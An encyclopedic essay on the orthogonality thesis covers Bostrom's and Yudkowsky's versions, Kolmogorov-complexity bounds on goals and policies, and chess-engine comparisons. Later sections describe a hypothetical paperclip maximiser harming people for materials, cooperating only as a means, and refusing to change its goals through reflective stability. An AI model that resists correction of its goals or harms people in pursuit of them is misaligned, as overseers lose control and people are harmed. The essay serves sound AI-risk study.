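# The orthogonality thesis and whether an agent's strategy machinery must be as complex as its goals

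## What the orthogonality thesis says

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of competence at planning and acting can be combined with almost any ultimate aim. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), and it has since become a common premise in arguments about the risks of advanced AI. Writers on the subject use it in particular to argue against inferring from a machine's high intelligence that it will want sensible or decent things.

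Bostrom's paper mostly concerns whether a very capable planner could have a trivial goal. A stronger version of the thesis, due to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, also implies that a trivial goal would not make the planner much simpler or more complicated.

The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom described it in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), where a superintelligence is an intellect vastly better than the best human brains in practically every field. In one version, a well-meaning team of programmers makes a mistake in the goal system, and the machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The example uses paperclips because they matter so little. If high intelligence brought worthwhile aims with it, or if pointless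 aims interfered with clear thinking, the problem should be apparent in an agent with a goal this trivial.

### Competence and aims in Bostrom and Hume

In the 2012 paper, Bostrom describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". On a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, every point would represent an agent that could exist. He then restates the idea more cautiously, saying that "more or less any level of intelligence" could "in principle" go with "more or less any final goal".

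"In principle" limits the claim to logical possibility. Bostrom adds in a footnote that it might still be hard in practice to give a superintelligence some chosen goal, even for people who knew how to build the intelligence. "More or less" covers a few exceptions that he calls weak constraints. A very unintelligent system may not have the memory for very complex motivations. An agent may also need to integrate a goal with its decision-making before it counts as having that goal, which takes processing power. And a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The memory and processing constraints mean that an agent with an intricate goal must have some minimum size. They do not rule out the paperclip maximiser, which combines a simple goal with a great deal of intelligence.

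By intelligence Bostrom means something like instrumental rationality, which he describes as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Some philosophers require more than this for "rationality". Bostrom borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that fall on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be superb at planning around it, and the thesis concerns only that kind of skill. Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis at greater length in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He thinks "efficiency" would be a better word, and keeps "intelligence" only because it is so well established.

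The separation of competence from aims goes back to David Hume. He argued that reason discovers what causes what, but that knowing one thing causes another moves nobody who is indifferent to both. The motive to act must therefore come from a desire, which he called a "passion", and reason only directs it. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he wrote that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He concluded that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on one's finger. For Hume, a desire can go wrong only by resting on a false belief about what exists or by leading to a poor choice of means, and even then the fault lies in the judgement. By this standard, a paperclip maximiser can be wrong about where to find iron, but not in wanting paperclips.

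Bostrom's thesis is about which agents could exist, and he says that it does not presuppose Hume's view, which is about what can motivate an agent. Some beliefs, such as a belief about what is right, might motivate without help from any desire. The thesis could still hold if a strong enough standing desire can override those beliefs, or if an agent can become very intelligent without ever acquiring them.

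### The parts of an agent

A terminal goal is what an agent wants for its own sake (Bostrom calls this a "final goal"). An instrumental goal is what it wants as a means to something else. For the paperclip maximiser, paperclips are terminal. Yudkowsky's *Paperclip maximizer* lists some of its likely instrumental goals: access to matter and energy, efficient technology, and whatever science it needs to develop that technology. It would study metallurgy only to make paperclips, and would stop once metallurgy no longer helped. Hume had noticed that people's will to use a particular means is likewise "only secondary" and lapses when they learn that the means does not work.

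There is less agreement about what it takes to have a goal. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) treats a goal as a mental state that steers behaviour towards actions likely to bring about some result and away from actions unlikely to. Armstrong uses an informal test based only on behaviour. By this test, an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. A machine that ends up making paperclips wherever it starts would pass, regardless of how it works internally.

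The other terms describe how an agent gets from a goal to an action. Suppose the paperclip maximiser has a workshop, some money and a year. It could bend wire by hand every day, or spend ten months building a factory and two months running it. Either plan becomes a policy once it is filled in to cover every situation the agent might meet. A policy is a complete rule that maps what the agent has observed to what it does next. The world model is the part of the agent that predicts what would follow from an action. Here it might predict a hundred thousand paperclips from hand-bending and fifty million from the factory. A utility function states a goal in numbers by giving each outcome a score. Yudkowsky gives the maximiser one that multiplies the number of paperclips by the number of seconds each of them lasts. The planner is the procedure that uses the predictions and scores to find a good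 policy, and in this case it selects the factory.

The planner looks for a policy π that maximizes the expected value of the utility function *U*. The planner and world model make up most of the agent's strategy machinery, meaning everything that makes it competent apart from the statement of its goal. If the agent's goal were staples instead, *U* would change, but the facts about wire, factories and money would not. Real agents need not have such clearly separate parts. Armstrong points out that neural networks and human beings do not have a clear, separate utility function, and for them the terms describe jobs done somewhere in the system.

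Description length, also known as Kolmogorov complexity, measures how complicated a thing is by the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces it. A row of a million identical paperclips has a short description because a program can specify the pattern once and repeat it, whereas a million paperclips scattered at random have a long one because the program has to record where each of them lies. The measure ignores how long the program takes to run, which matters for the thesis because an agent with a short description can still need an enormous amount of computation.

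### The weak form and the strong form

Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the thesis in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on the online reference site Arbital. The weak form is that since making paperclips is a tractable goal (an agent can feasibly work out how to pursue it), some possible agent pursues it with high intelligence. The strong form adds that this agent need not be "twisted or complicated or inefficient", and that the only difficulty in its thinking is working out which policies lead to many paperclips.

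Yudkowsky explains the strong form with a comparison. If rich aliens offered humanity a fortune for every paperclip, people would have no special intellectual trouble working out how to make a great many, and they would not forget to eat or to do useful research along the way. According to the strong form, an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake can be at least as good at making them as one that makes them for pay. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar claim in *Orthogonality*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that, in principle, pursuing something for its own sake is almost never much harder than pursuing it as a means.

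The comparison also shows how the strong form could be false. Perhaps an agent could go on wanting paperclips only if a blind spot kept it from noticing how pointless they are, and perhaps that blind spot would damage the rest of its thinking. The paid agent would not need the blind spot and could become much more intelligent. The weak form might still be true in that case, since a somewhat impaired paperclip maximiser could be very clever. Yudkowsky adds that it would count against the thesis if an agent found it unusually hard to remain a paperclip maximiser while modifying itself, or to design successors with the same aim. Defenders could not dismiss this as part of the difficulty of making paperclips.

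Both forms of the thesis claim that at least one possible agent design fits a given goal, not that every kind of agent can have every goal. Yudkowsky's own counterexample to the broader claim is AIXI-tl, a mathematically specified agent that maximises a reward signal under limits on computing time and program length. Its goals can concern only what reaches its senses, so nobody could easily rework it to have a goal about how many diamonds exist in the outside world.

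In the comments beneath Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky suggested a rough figure for "no extra difficulty": a paperclip maximiser could be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources, and about as advanced in its technology. Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, had assumed a stricter standard, under which the gap shrinks to nothing as systems grow more sophisticated. A permanent 3% efficiency penalty for unusual goals would therefore refute the thesis by Christiano's standard but not by Yudkowsky's.

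In *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), Jessica Taylor, a critic of the strong form, interprets "complication" as length of code. On that reading, the strong form means that an agent's code should be about as long as the code for its intelligence plus the code for its goal.

### Goals the thesis leaves out

Yudkowsky excludes goals that nobody could work out how to pursue. His example uses SHA-512, a standard procedure that scrambles any input into a string of 512 bits. An agent might want the scrambled version of the universe's quantum state to be zero as often as possible. This goal has a short description, but nobody could compute how to achieve it, no matter how much aliens offered to pay. He also excludes contradictory goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, and goals that dictate the agent's reasons instead of a result, such as making paperclips for some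 terminal reason other than valuing paperclips.

Armstrong says that the thesis is false if taken literally, and he excludes goals that are too long. An agent could not function if writing down its goal took five planets' worth of material, or if checking the goal took twenty years each time. He also excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as the wish to be much less efficient. He allows contradictory goals. He argues that an intelligence could set out to disprove a basic rule of logic and would soon see that this amounts to proving classical logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally tried to do. He and Yudkowsky disagree about little here, since Armstrong is asking whether an agent can *have* a goal and Yudkowsky is asking whether it can do well at it.

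Excluding some goals risks making the thesis trivial. A commenter on the Arbital entry objected that if "goal" just means whatever a powerful agent can want, the thesis is true by definition and uninformative. That objection would be fair if defenders excluded each problematic goal only when someone raised it. But one can mostly apply the exclusions above by looking at the goal, before knowing anything about how intelligent agents turn out.

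### Possible, no harder, likely

Much of the confusion about the thesis comes from treating three claims as one: that a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser is possible, that it is no harder to build than an equally capable agent with another goal, and that somebody is likely to build one.

Bostrom states the possibility claim, which is the weakest of these. A single design would establish it, even one too large and slow for anyone to run.

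In the strong form of the thesis, "no harder to build" means that the finished agent needs no extra machinery. Yudkowsky and Soares state in their supplement that the thesis does not cover whether engineers can give the agent a chosen goal, and that any given method of growing AIs will make some preferences easier to instil than others.

How likely an AI system is to have particular goals depends on facts about the world, such as what developers want, how they train their systems and which systems survive competition. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) reads the thesis modestly, as the claim that high intelligence does not guarantee any particular final goals. But the word "orthogonal" can suggest the stronger claim that intelligence and goals are unrelated, because in statistics people often take it to mean "uncorrelated". *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post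 on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that people defend the claim about possibility and then argue as if they had shown that dangerous goals are probable. The complaint is sound, because possibility alone implies nothing about probability. The post's author ran two informal polls on what the thesis implies. In one, 14 of 16 respondents chose "no relationship or only an extremely weak relationship" between intelligence and goals. In the other, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose options about theoretical possibility. The samples are tiny, and an early comment probably swayed the second group, so the polls cannot show how common the mistake is.

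*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 post, accepts the possibility claim but rejects the rest of the thesis. It argues that among agents that have to persist and compete, goals that favour the growth of intelligence itself have a systematic advantage.

The question of complexity mainly concerns the phrase "no harder" in the strong form, and whether one of two equally competent agents with different goals needs a longer program or more computation. On the strong form, a paperclip maximiser and an equally capable agent with human-like values could share nearly all their strategy machinery and differ mainly in the statement of the goal. Since human values take far more words to write down than "as many paperclips as possible", the paperclip maximiser might even be slightly simpler. Bostrom similarly remarks that an AI with such a simple goal would be easier to create than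 one with human-like values. But only the goal would be simpler, because the agent would still have to know about ore, factories and people, and a trivial aim does not make those easier to understand.

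## How the complexities of a goal, a planner and a policy are related

Jessica Taylor's reading of the strong form amounts to a sum, in which K stands for description length:

K(agent) ≈ K(intelligence) + K(goal) + constant

If this is right, swapping a simple goal for a complicated one lengthens the agent only by the difference in length between the two goals. Part of this claim follows from standard mathematics, but the rest depends on an assumption about planners.

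The mathematics applies most directly to the policy. A real agent's code is at least as long as K(policy). It is usually much longer, because engineers and evolution rarely produce the shortest program.

### A goal on a grid

Suppose an agent stands on one cell of a 10 by 10 board. At each step it can move up, down, left or right, or stay where it is. Some cells are marked, and the agent's goal is to go to the nearest marked cell and stay there.

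The planner is a short search routine. It checks the agent's own cell, then the cells one step away, then those two steps away, and so on until it finds a marked cell. It then outputs a step towards that cell, or "stay" if the agent is already there, and breaks ties by a fixed rule. The world model consists of the size of the board and the effect of each move. The goal is the list of marked cells, so marking different cells changes the goal but not the planner or the world model.

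Picking out one of N possibilities takes about log₂ N bits. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) states the general rule that any item from a list of at most 2ⁿ items has a description of at most n bits plus a constant. This rule covers every case here.

| What someone has to specify | Possibilities | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| One marked cell | 100 | 7 (6.6 before rounding up) |
| Two marked cells | 4,950 | 13 (12.3 before rounding up) |
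| Any set of marked cells | 2¹⁰⁰ | 100 |
| Any table with an action for every cell | 5¹⁰⁰ | about 232 |

The last row gives the number of bits needed to write down a policy directly, without a planner. Each cell needs one of five actions, which takes log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. The gap between 7 bits and 232 is typical of planning problems. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) note in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a reward function is usually a much more succinct description of a task than the policy is.

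Some sets of marks have descriptions far shorter than 100 bits. A chessboard pattern has fifty marked cells, but one rule generates them all by marking each cell whose row and column numbers add up to an even number. The complexity of a goal depends on how irregular the pattern is, so a goal with many marked cells can still be simple.

### The goal adds at most its own length

Suppose one planner accepts any goal as an input. Then a programmer can build the policy by joining the shortest program for the planner, the shortest program for the world model, a description of the goal, and a fixed instruction to run the planner on the other two. The shortest program for the policy cannot be longer than this one, so

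K(policy) ≤ K(planner) + K(world model) + K(goal | planner, world model) + a small term

The vertical bar means "given". K(goal | planner, world model) is the length of the shortest program that outputs the goal when it receives the planner and the world model as input. It is never much more than K(goal), because the program can ignore its input. It may be much less. For example, if the goal is about paperclips and the world model already covers them, the program needs only a pointer to that part of the model.

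The small term covers the joining instruction and the information that shows where one piece ends and the next begins. Bédard (2025) derives it for two pieces in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, and the same argument extends to three. With the plainest kind of program, the number of bits needed to mark the boundaries grows with the logarithm of the lengths. If the end of each program must be clear from the program itself, as in ordinary programming languages, the term is a constant.

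On the grid, the upper bound on the policy's complexity is the length of the search routine and the rules of the board, plus 7 bits if the goal is a single marked cell or 100 bits if it is an arbitrary set of marked cells. The 93-bit difference comes entirely from the goal.

On such a small board, the ceiling is higher than it needs to be. Even a short search routine of 125 characters takes 1,000 bits at eight bits a character, while the full table of actions takes only 232. The routine saves space on larger boards. On a board of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, specifying one marked cell takes 20 bits and the table takes 2.3 million, but the routine's length hardly changes.

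All of these lengths also depend on the programming language. Bédard gives the example of Lisp and Python. The lengths of an object's shortest programs in the two languages differ by at most a fixed number of bits, which is the same for every object and is roughly the length of a translator between the languages. That number can be large, so a difference of a few dozen bits between two agents means little. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that someone could invent a language in which "0" is the entire code for a chosen planner and goal. They therefore restrict their results to "reasonable" languages, in which basic operations have short programs.

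Bédard proves that no program can compute K exactly for every object. If one could, a short search program could use it to find the first string with a complexity above a million bits. But the search program would then be a short description of that string, which is a contradiction. People can therefore show that an agent is simple by finding a short program for it, but they can rarely show that no shorter program exists.

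The upper bound also depends on the assumption that one planner accepts any goal. Armstrong and Mindermann build this into their definitions by treating a planner as a function that takes a reward function and outputs a policy. Applying such a function to its input takes very little code, so the policy cannot be much more complex than the planner and the reward function together. The assumption is plainly true of the search routine. Much of the disagreement between defenders and critics of strong orthogonality is about whether it is also true of a planner that is competent in the real world, and the bound cannot settle that.

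### The policy must contain what the goal changes

The upper bound leaves open whether a clever design could do better, perhaps by fitting a 100-bit goal into a 40-bit policy. On the grid this is impossible for nearly all goals. Anyone who has the policy can recover the goal with a very short program, which goes through all 100 cells and lists those where the action is "stay". If the policy had a 40-bit description, that description and the listing program would together describe the marks in little more than 40 bits, and for most sets of marks no description that short exists. In general, if a short program can read the goal off the behaviour, then

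K(policy) ≥ K(goal) − K(reading program) − a small term

Most sets of marks have no short description because there are too few short programs to describe them. There are two strings of one bit, four of two bits, eight of three bits and so on, which makes fewer than 2ᵏ programs shorter than k bits. Each program outputs at most one set, so fewer than 2⁹⁰ sets have descriptions shorter than 90 bits. That is fewer than one in a thousand of the 2¹⁰⁰ sets.

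The same count applies to policies, because different sets of marks almost always lead to different policies. It holds in every programming language and, Bédard notes, even if the programs are given extra information that doesn't count toward their length. If someone supplied the search routine, the rules of the board and an encyclopaedia, at least 999 in every 1,000 of these policies would still need 90 bits or more, so a better planner cannot remove the need for the information that a complicated goal adds.

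Goal-directed behaviour is also rare among possible tables of actions. Of the 5¹⁰⁰ tables, at most 2¹⁰⁰, or about one in 6 × 10³⁹, amount to seeking the nearest mark in some set. Nearly all the others have no pattern, so describing each one takes close to the full 232 bits.

"Policy" here means the whole rule, including what the agent would do in cells it never visits. Someone who watches the agent start in a corner and walk to a mark learns where that mark is and that no nearer cell has one, but nothing about the rest of the board. If the agent always starts in that corner, most of the 100 bits don't affect what it does, and a much shorter program could produce the same walk.

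Differences between goals that never affect behaviour add nothing to the complexity of the policy. For example, if the agent stays where it is when its search finds no mark, then marking every cell and marking none lead to the same policy. More generally, as Armstrong and Mindermann mention, multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change the best policy. If that number has a thousand random digits, it adds about 3,300 bits to the statement of the goal and none to K(policy). A particular agent might store all the digits, but another agent could behave identically without them.

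The upper and lower bounds fit together in a single equation. Bédard proves a "chain rule" for description length: up to a constant, the complexity of a pair of objects is the complexity of one of them plus the complexity of the other given the shortest program for the first. One can apply the rule to a goal and a policy, starting with either of them, and the total must come out the same. Rearranging gives

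K(policy) ≈ [K(goal) − K(goal | policy)] + K(policy | goal)

The term in brackets is the part of the goal that shows in the behaviour. It is about 100 bits for a typical set of marks and about 7 bits for a typical single mark. The thousand-digit multiplier adds 3,300 bits to both K(goal) and K(goal | policy), so their difference does not change.

K(policy | goal) is the information someone who knows the goal would still need to reconstruct the policy. It has no fixed relation to the goal's complexity. On the open board, this information is at most the search routine and the rules of movement. If someone puts up walls between cells, the agent also needs a map of them. Describing an arbitrary arrangement of walls takes 180 bits, one for each pair of neighbouring cells, even if the goal is still a single mark.

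K(policy | goal) can also shrink almost to zero. If every cell has a mark, the policy is "always stay", and neither the search routine nor the map of walls affects behaviour. An agent with this goal might still contain an excellent planner that it never needs. Taylor's sum would then describe the agent's code but greatly overstate the complexity of its policy.

### Short programs and fast programs

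Description length ignores running time. In chess, for example, a short program can encode the rules, examine every possible continuation to the end of the game, and choose the move with the best guaranteed result. This program would play perfectly, so perfect chess has a description of at most a few thousand bytes, although no computer could finish the search. A table with the best move for every position would give its answers immediately, but it would be too big for any computer to store. The table and the searching program specify the same policy, so K is the same for both.

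Practical chess programs, which look a limited distance ahead and estimate who is winning, can still be very short. The Top Chess Engine Championship holds a side event for programs of at most 4,096 bytes. According to Chessdom's *Tiniest of engines produce a 3000 ELO+ show at TCEC 4k*, the contestants play above grandmaster level, and the two best, Ice4 and 4ku, have ratings above 3,000. Ice4 was rated 3,041 when it won the event's fourth edition, according to Chessdom's *Ice4 is the strongest 4k chess engine*.

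The limit of 4,096 bytes does not include the compiler. kz04px explains in *4ku* that the small version of the program is compressed source code attached to a script, which compiles the code each time someone runs it. This is a practical example of how description length depends on the language.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took nearly the opposite approach. They trained neural networks of up to 270 million parameters to choose moves without any explicit search. Stockfish 16, a leading search-based program, scored the legal moves in 10 million games, which produced about 15 billion data points for training. The resulting policy reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against human players on the website Lichess, which is also grandmaster level, but it did not copy Stockfish perfectly.

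This kind of policy is "amortised", meaning that most of the computation happens in advance. Stockfish searched once, to produce the training data, and the network can then pick a move without searching. At two bytes per parameter, the largest network would take 540 megabytes, more than 130,000 times the limit for the tiny programs.

The comparison is rough. The ratings come from different pools of opponents, so they do not show which program is stronger. The size of the network is also only an upper limit on its description length, since a shorter program might be able to regenerate it. Still, both kinds of program have the goal of winning at chess and play extremely well, so the enormous difference in their size is not due to a difference in their goals.

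Some measures of complexity count both a program's length and its running time. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss two, Kt and KT. Kt adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length, so each doubling of the time adds one bit. KT adds the running time itself. If the short program for perfect chess searched for 10¹²⁰ steps, it would still be simple by Kt, because the search would add only about 400 bits, but its KT would exceed 10¹²⁰.

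The strong form of the thesis covers computation as well as code length. In the words of the Arbital entry, the agent should be "as tractable as the goal". Even an agent with very short code would fail this condition if it needed a thousand times as much computation as an equally capable agent with a different goal. The upper bound on K(policy) does not rule this out, because a planner that accepts any goal might be much slower than one designed for a particular goal.

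### Goals stated by reference

A goal can be short even when the values it refers to take many pages to describe. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the example of an AI whose final goal is to "Maximize the realization of the values described in the envelope." This goal is one sentence long whether the envelope holds one word or a thousand pages. The AI does not know at first what is in the envelope, but it can form hypotheses and assign probabilities to them.

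If an envelope in one corner of the grid holds a 100-bit list of target cells, the agent can walk to the corner, read the list and then go to the nearest cell on it. This rule is short and works for all 2¹⁰⁰ possible lists, so it might seem to get around the lower bound.

But the rule does not contain any particular list. The 100 bits are only in the envelope until the agent reads them, and after that the agent has to remember them or keep checking the envelope. A program that reproduced the agent's behaviour from then on, without the envelope, would have to include the list. Pointing to the envelope saves the designers from writing down the goal, but the information still has to reach the agent before it can affect what the agent does.

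Pointing also requires more of the agent's machinery, because the agent has to find the envelope and understand what it reads. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's book, compares such an AI to a person who wants to help a friend but does not know what she needs, and so acts on a best guess while trying to find out more. The post also describes a proposal by Paul Christiano in which the AI's goal refers to whatever values a certain simulated human would report after a great deal of computation. The designers would specify this human as the simplest system that fits detailed data about a real person. The sentence that states this goal is short, but the goal also includes the data, which could be enormous.

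A reference can also be too hard to work out. If the cells of the grid are numbered from 00 to 99, a goal could be to mark the cell whose number matches the two digits of π starting at the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal place. Only one cell qualifies, so the right policy is one of the 100 that mark a single cell, and specifying it takes only about 7 bits beyond the search routine and the rules of the board. But nobody has a feasible way to compute those two digits. An agent with this goal would have to guess, even though one of those 100 simple programs would achieve it.

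### Goals too large to hold

An agent must also be able to represent its goal. Bostrom and Armstrong both make an exception for goals that are too complicated for the agent. They need this exception because an agent with 50 bits of memory for its goal can distinguish at most 2⁵⁰ goals, while the grid has 2¹⁰⁰ sets of marks. The agent could represent only about one in 10¹⁵ of those sets, however good it was at searching.

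An agent with too little memory to hold its goal can store the goal elsewhere, much as a judge can apply a legal code without memorising it. This works only if the agent can look up the relevant part quickly. Storing the goal elsewhere would not help with Armstrong's example of a goal that takes twenty years to check.

Bostrom points out that an agent may even have a reason to simplify its own goal. Part of its utility function might take a lot of resources to store or process and be very unlikely ever to affect a decision. The agent could then serve its goal better overall by deleting that part and using the resources for something else. If the agent on the grid expects never to leave the left half of the board, it can forget the marks on the right half and save 50 bits with almost no loss to its goal.

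### Whether the machinery must match the goal

A policy must contain the part of its goal that affects behaviour, but the complexity of the rest of the policy need not depend on the complexity of the goal. Whether an agent's strategy machinery has to "match" its goal therefore depends on whether "match" means containing that part of the goal or being similarly complex.

An agent's planner and goal need not be equally complex. The same search routine works for a 7-bit goal and for a 100-bit goal, so it cannot be equal in complexity to both.

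The machinery also need not be at least as complex as the goal, which is another thing "match" might mean. On the board of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, an arbitrary set of marks takes a million bits to state, but a 1,000-bit search routine is enough to pursue it. The policy, however, must be at least as complex as the parts of the goal that affect behaviour. This may be why people find it natural to think that a complicated goal needs a complicated agent. The agent as a whole does have to be complicated, but only because it includes the goal.

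The machinery can also be more complex than the goal. The goal of winning at chess can be stated in far less than 4,096 bytes of code, but the machinery used to pursue it ranges from a 4,096-byte program to a 540-megabyte network. A paperclip maximiser's machinery can likewise be more complex than its goal.

Finally, "match" could mean that a more complex goal takes more computation to pursue, but on the grid, the 100-bit goal takes much less searching than the 7-bit goal. With the 100-bit goal, about half the cells typically have a mark, so the search routine finds one after checking about two cells on average. With the 7-bit goal, there is a single mark at a random location, and the same routine has to check about fifty cells on average.

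## The case that competence and goals can be separated

The upper bound on a policy's complexity assumes a planner that accepts any goal. The search routine on the grid is such a planner, but it only has to find a path across a board. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis argue that a planner competent in the real world could also accept almost any goal. Some of their arguments show at most that a very intelligent paperclip maximiser could exist. Others, if they work, show that it would need no extra machinery.

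### The payment argument

On Arbital, Yudkowsky sets out two questions that an agent making paperclips for money has to answer: how many paperclips a given policy would produce, and how to find a policy that produces many. Both are questions of fact. The answers depend on wire, factories and prices, not on the agent's reason for making paperclips.

The paid agent acts on the answers only because paperclips bring in money. Another agent could act on them directly. In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares describe such a mind as having the calculations "hooked right into the action system". This mind does the same calculations as the paid agent, so it should be at least as good at making paperclips.

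Yudkowsky and Soares use tiny titanium cubes as their example. Someone who had to sell cubes to feed a family would keep going even if cubes were boring, unless other work paid as well. An agent that always takes whatever action leads to the most cubes would also keep going, because boredom plays no part in how it chooses. It might still understand boredom and morality. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a sufficiently intelligent agent of this kind could do extremely well in a written ethics exam, since it could work out which action is the most moral without being motivated to act on the answer.

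This relies on a modest version of a point from Hume, who observed that writers on morality slide from claims about what is the case to claims about what ought to be. Yudkowsky needs only the weaker point that people can settle many facts, such as whether it is sunny, without deciding what is better than what. He does not need Hume's view that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is". A paperclip maximiser could choose its actions by answering only factual questions. If it took a person apart for raw materials, it would not be disagreeing with anyone about the value of human life, because it would never have considered the question.

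If the argument works, it supports the strong form, since the new agent needs nothing that the paid agent lacked. The step from one agent to the other is doubtful. A person who makes paperclips for money also brings curiosity, pride and a dislike of wasting time to the job. If the person thinks well partly because of those motives, an agent that wanted only paperclips would need a substitute for them.

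### Curiosity, patience and cooperation

Yudkowsky argues that a paperclip maximiser would study physics to make more paperclips, even though it has no interest in physics for its own sake. Anyone who objects that it would fall behind agents that enjoy learning has already seen that studying physics is a better policy for making paperclips, and an agent at least as good at planning would see this too.

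If Anyone Builds It's *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent* explains how an agent could decide what to investigate without feeling curious. The agent estimates the "value of information", which is how much better it expects to do if it finds something out before acting. Suppose an agent that makes paperclips notices a discoloured patch of ground. Digging there would use resources that could make 10 paperclips, and there is a 1% chance of finding enough ore to make 5,000. The agent digs because the expected gain of 50 paperclips is more than the 10 it gives up.

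Often nobody can estimate the benefit of a discovery in advance, and human curiosity seems to help most in those cases. But an agent can learn from experience how often apparently pointless investigations turn out to be useful, and set aside time for them. It might always investigate a strange squawking noise, but dig up odd patches of ground only when digging takes little effort.

The same essay describes a hypothetical superintelligence that controls a billion galaxies and wants only to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake. It might use up one galaxy over a million years trying different cheesecakes, never the same one twice, and then make the tastiest one for the rest of time. It experiments for so long because even a slight improvement would apply across all the remaining galaxies, not because it values novelty.

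Cooperation can be a means in the same way. Armstrong notes that almost any agent would benefit from being able to work with others of similar ability, which takes skill at negotiating, threatening and cajoling. An agent that cooperates only as a means would stop once cooperation no longer served its goal. That would give its partners good reason to worry, but it would not make the agent less competent.

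Some critics object that an agent that wants resources for their own sake will always be better at acquiring them than one that wants them for paperclips. Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* answers by comparing the two agents' plans. A paperclip maximiser needs matter, so it explores space to find some. That requires building probes, which requires laying rails to carry titanium, which requires pushing a lever. At each step, the agent has to avoid spoiling the larger plan. An agent that wants only resources has to take the same steps and avoid the same kinds of mistakes, and neither agent has to think much about its final goal while laying rails. The paperclip maximiser only has to check one more thing, whether it can still turn the resources into paperclips.

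This is a good argument that a terminal goal of making paperclips adds little to the work of planning. It is less convincing for a goal that affects many small decisions. The Arbital entry gives the example of an agent that must make sure none of its own computations are sentient, and says these checks might add 5% to the work.

These replies also describe what a capable planner could work out, and an agent may not have learned to plan that way. A commenter on *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, a post with a similar argument, points out that AI systems trained by reward learn to explore if exploring increases their reward, but not if they can solve their training environment without it. So a terminal desire for knowledge is unnecessary, but an agent trained only on bending wire might well be incurious. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves allow that language models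 may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did.

### Why an agent would keep its goal

Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent agent able to rewrite its own code would not replace a trivial goal with a better one. In his thought experiment, Gandhi does not want anyone to be murdered, and someone offers him a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he expects that taking the pill would lead to murders, and he judges that outcome by his current values. A paperclip maximiser would likewise refuse to become benevolent because it would expect fewer paperclips as a result. An agent that keeps its goals in this way, even when it could change them, is called reflectively stable.

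Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an agent has no reason to change its goal now just because it might be perfectly happy with the new one afterwards. If a pill made people obsessed with titanium cubes, they would later beg not to go back to their old values, but hardly anyone would see that as a reason to take the pill.

Bostrom describes several reasons, besides saving storage, for an agent to deliberately change its final goals. It might do so to win the trust of trading partners who can inspect its goals, or because others care about what it wants. It might also have a goal about its own values, such as becoming compassionate. These exceptions fit the Gandhi argument, because in each case the change serves the agent's present goals.

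*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, raises a more basic objection. It argues that instrumental rationality requires agents to take suitable means to the goals they have, but does not require them to keep those goals. Once an agent abandons a goal, it no longer has that goal and so cannot be failing to pursue it.

The objection may be correct about what rationality requires, but it matters less for an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected number of paperclips. Such an agent would not take the pill, because it expects fewer paperclips if it does. The Gandhi argument works well for agents of this design and less well for agents that choose in looser ways, as people do. It supports one part of the strong form, that a paperclip maximiser would not need a blind spot to stop it from rejecting its own goal. It does not show that every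 agent would preserve its goal through many rounds of changes to its own code.

### The size of the space of possible minds

Bostrom describes a space of all possible minds, in which human minds form a small, tight cluster. Even people who seem as different as the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours in this space, because their brains have the same layers and types of cell. AI systems could lie far outside the cluster, but intuitions about what any intelligent being would want come only from experience of human minds.

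Yudkowsky argues that if it takes a million bits to specify a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, and the claim that no mind has a certain property is false if even one of them has it.

This argument is useful against the assumption that all AIs must want the same thing, but it is weak evidence for anything more. A huge space can still lack a particular kind of object. Most of its contents may also be useless, just as nearly all the possible tables of actions on the grid had no pattern. At best the argument supports the weak form, and only with a further reason to think that some paperclip maximisers in the space are intelligent.

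### Designs with a free slot for the goal

A more direct way to show that a planner can accept any goal is to describe such a planner. The simplest example is the textbook agent that picks the policy with the highest expected utility. Its choice rule contains the utility function *U* as a free variable, so a programmer can replace the goal without changing the planner.

AIXI, an idealised agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, shows how general such a planner can be. It considers every computer program that might be generating what it observes. A program *l* bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ˡ, so simpler explanations count for more. AIXI discards programs that conflict with its observations, then takes the action with the highest expected total reward across those that remain. This short definition stays the same whether the agent has to learn chess, chemistry or paperclip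 manufacture.

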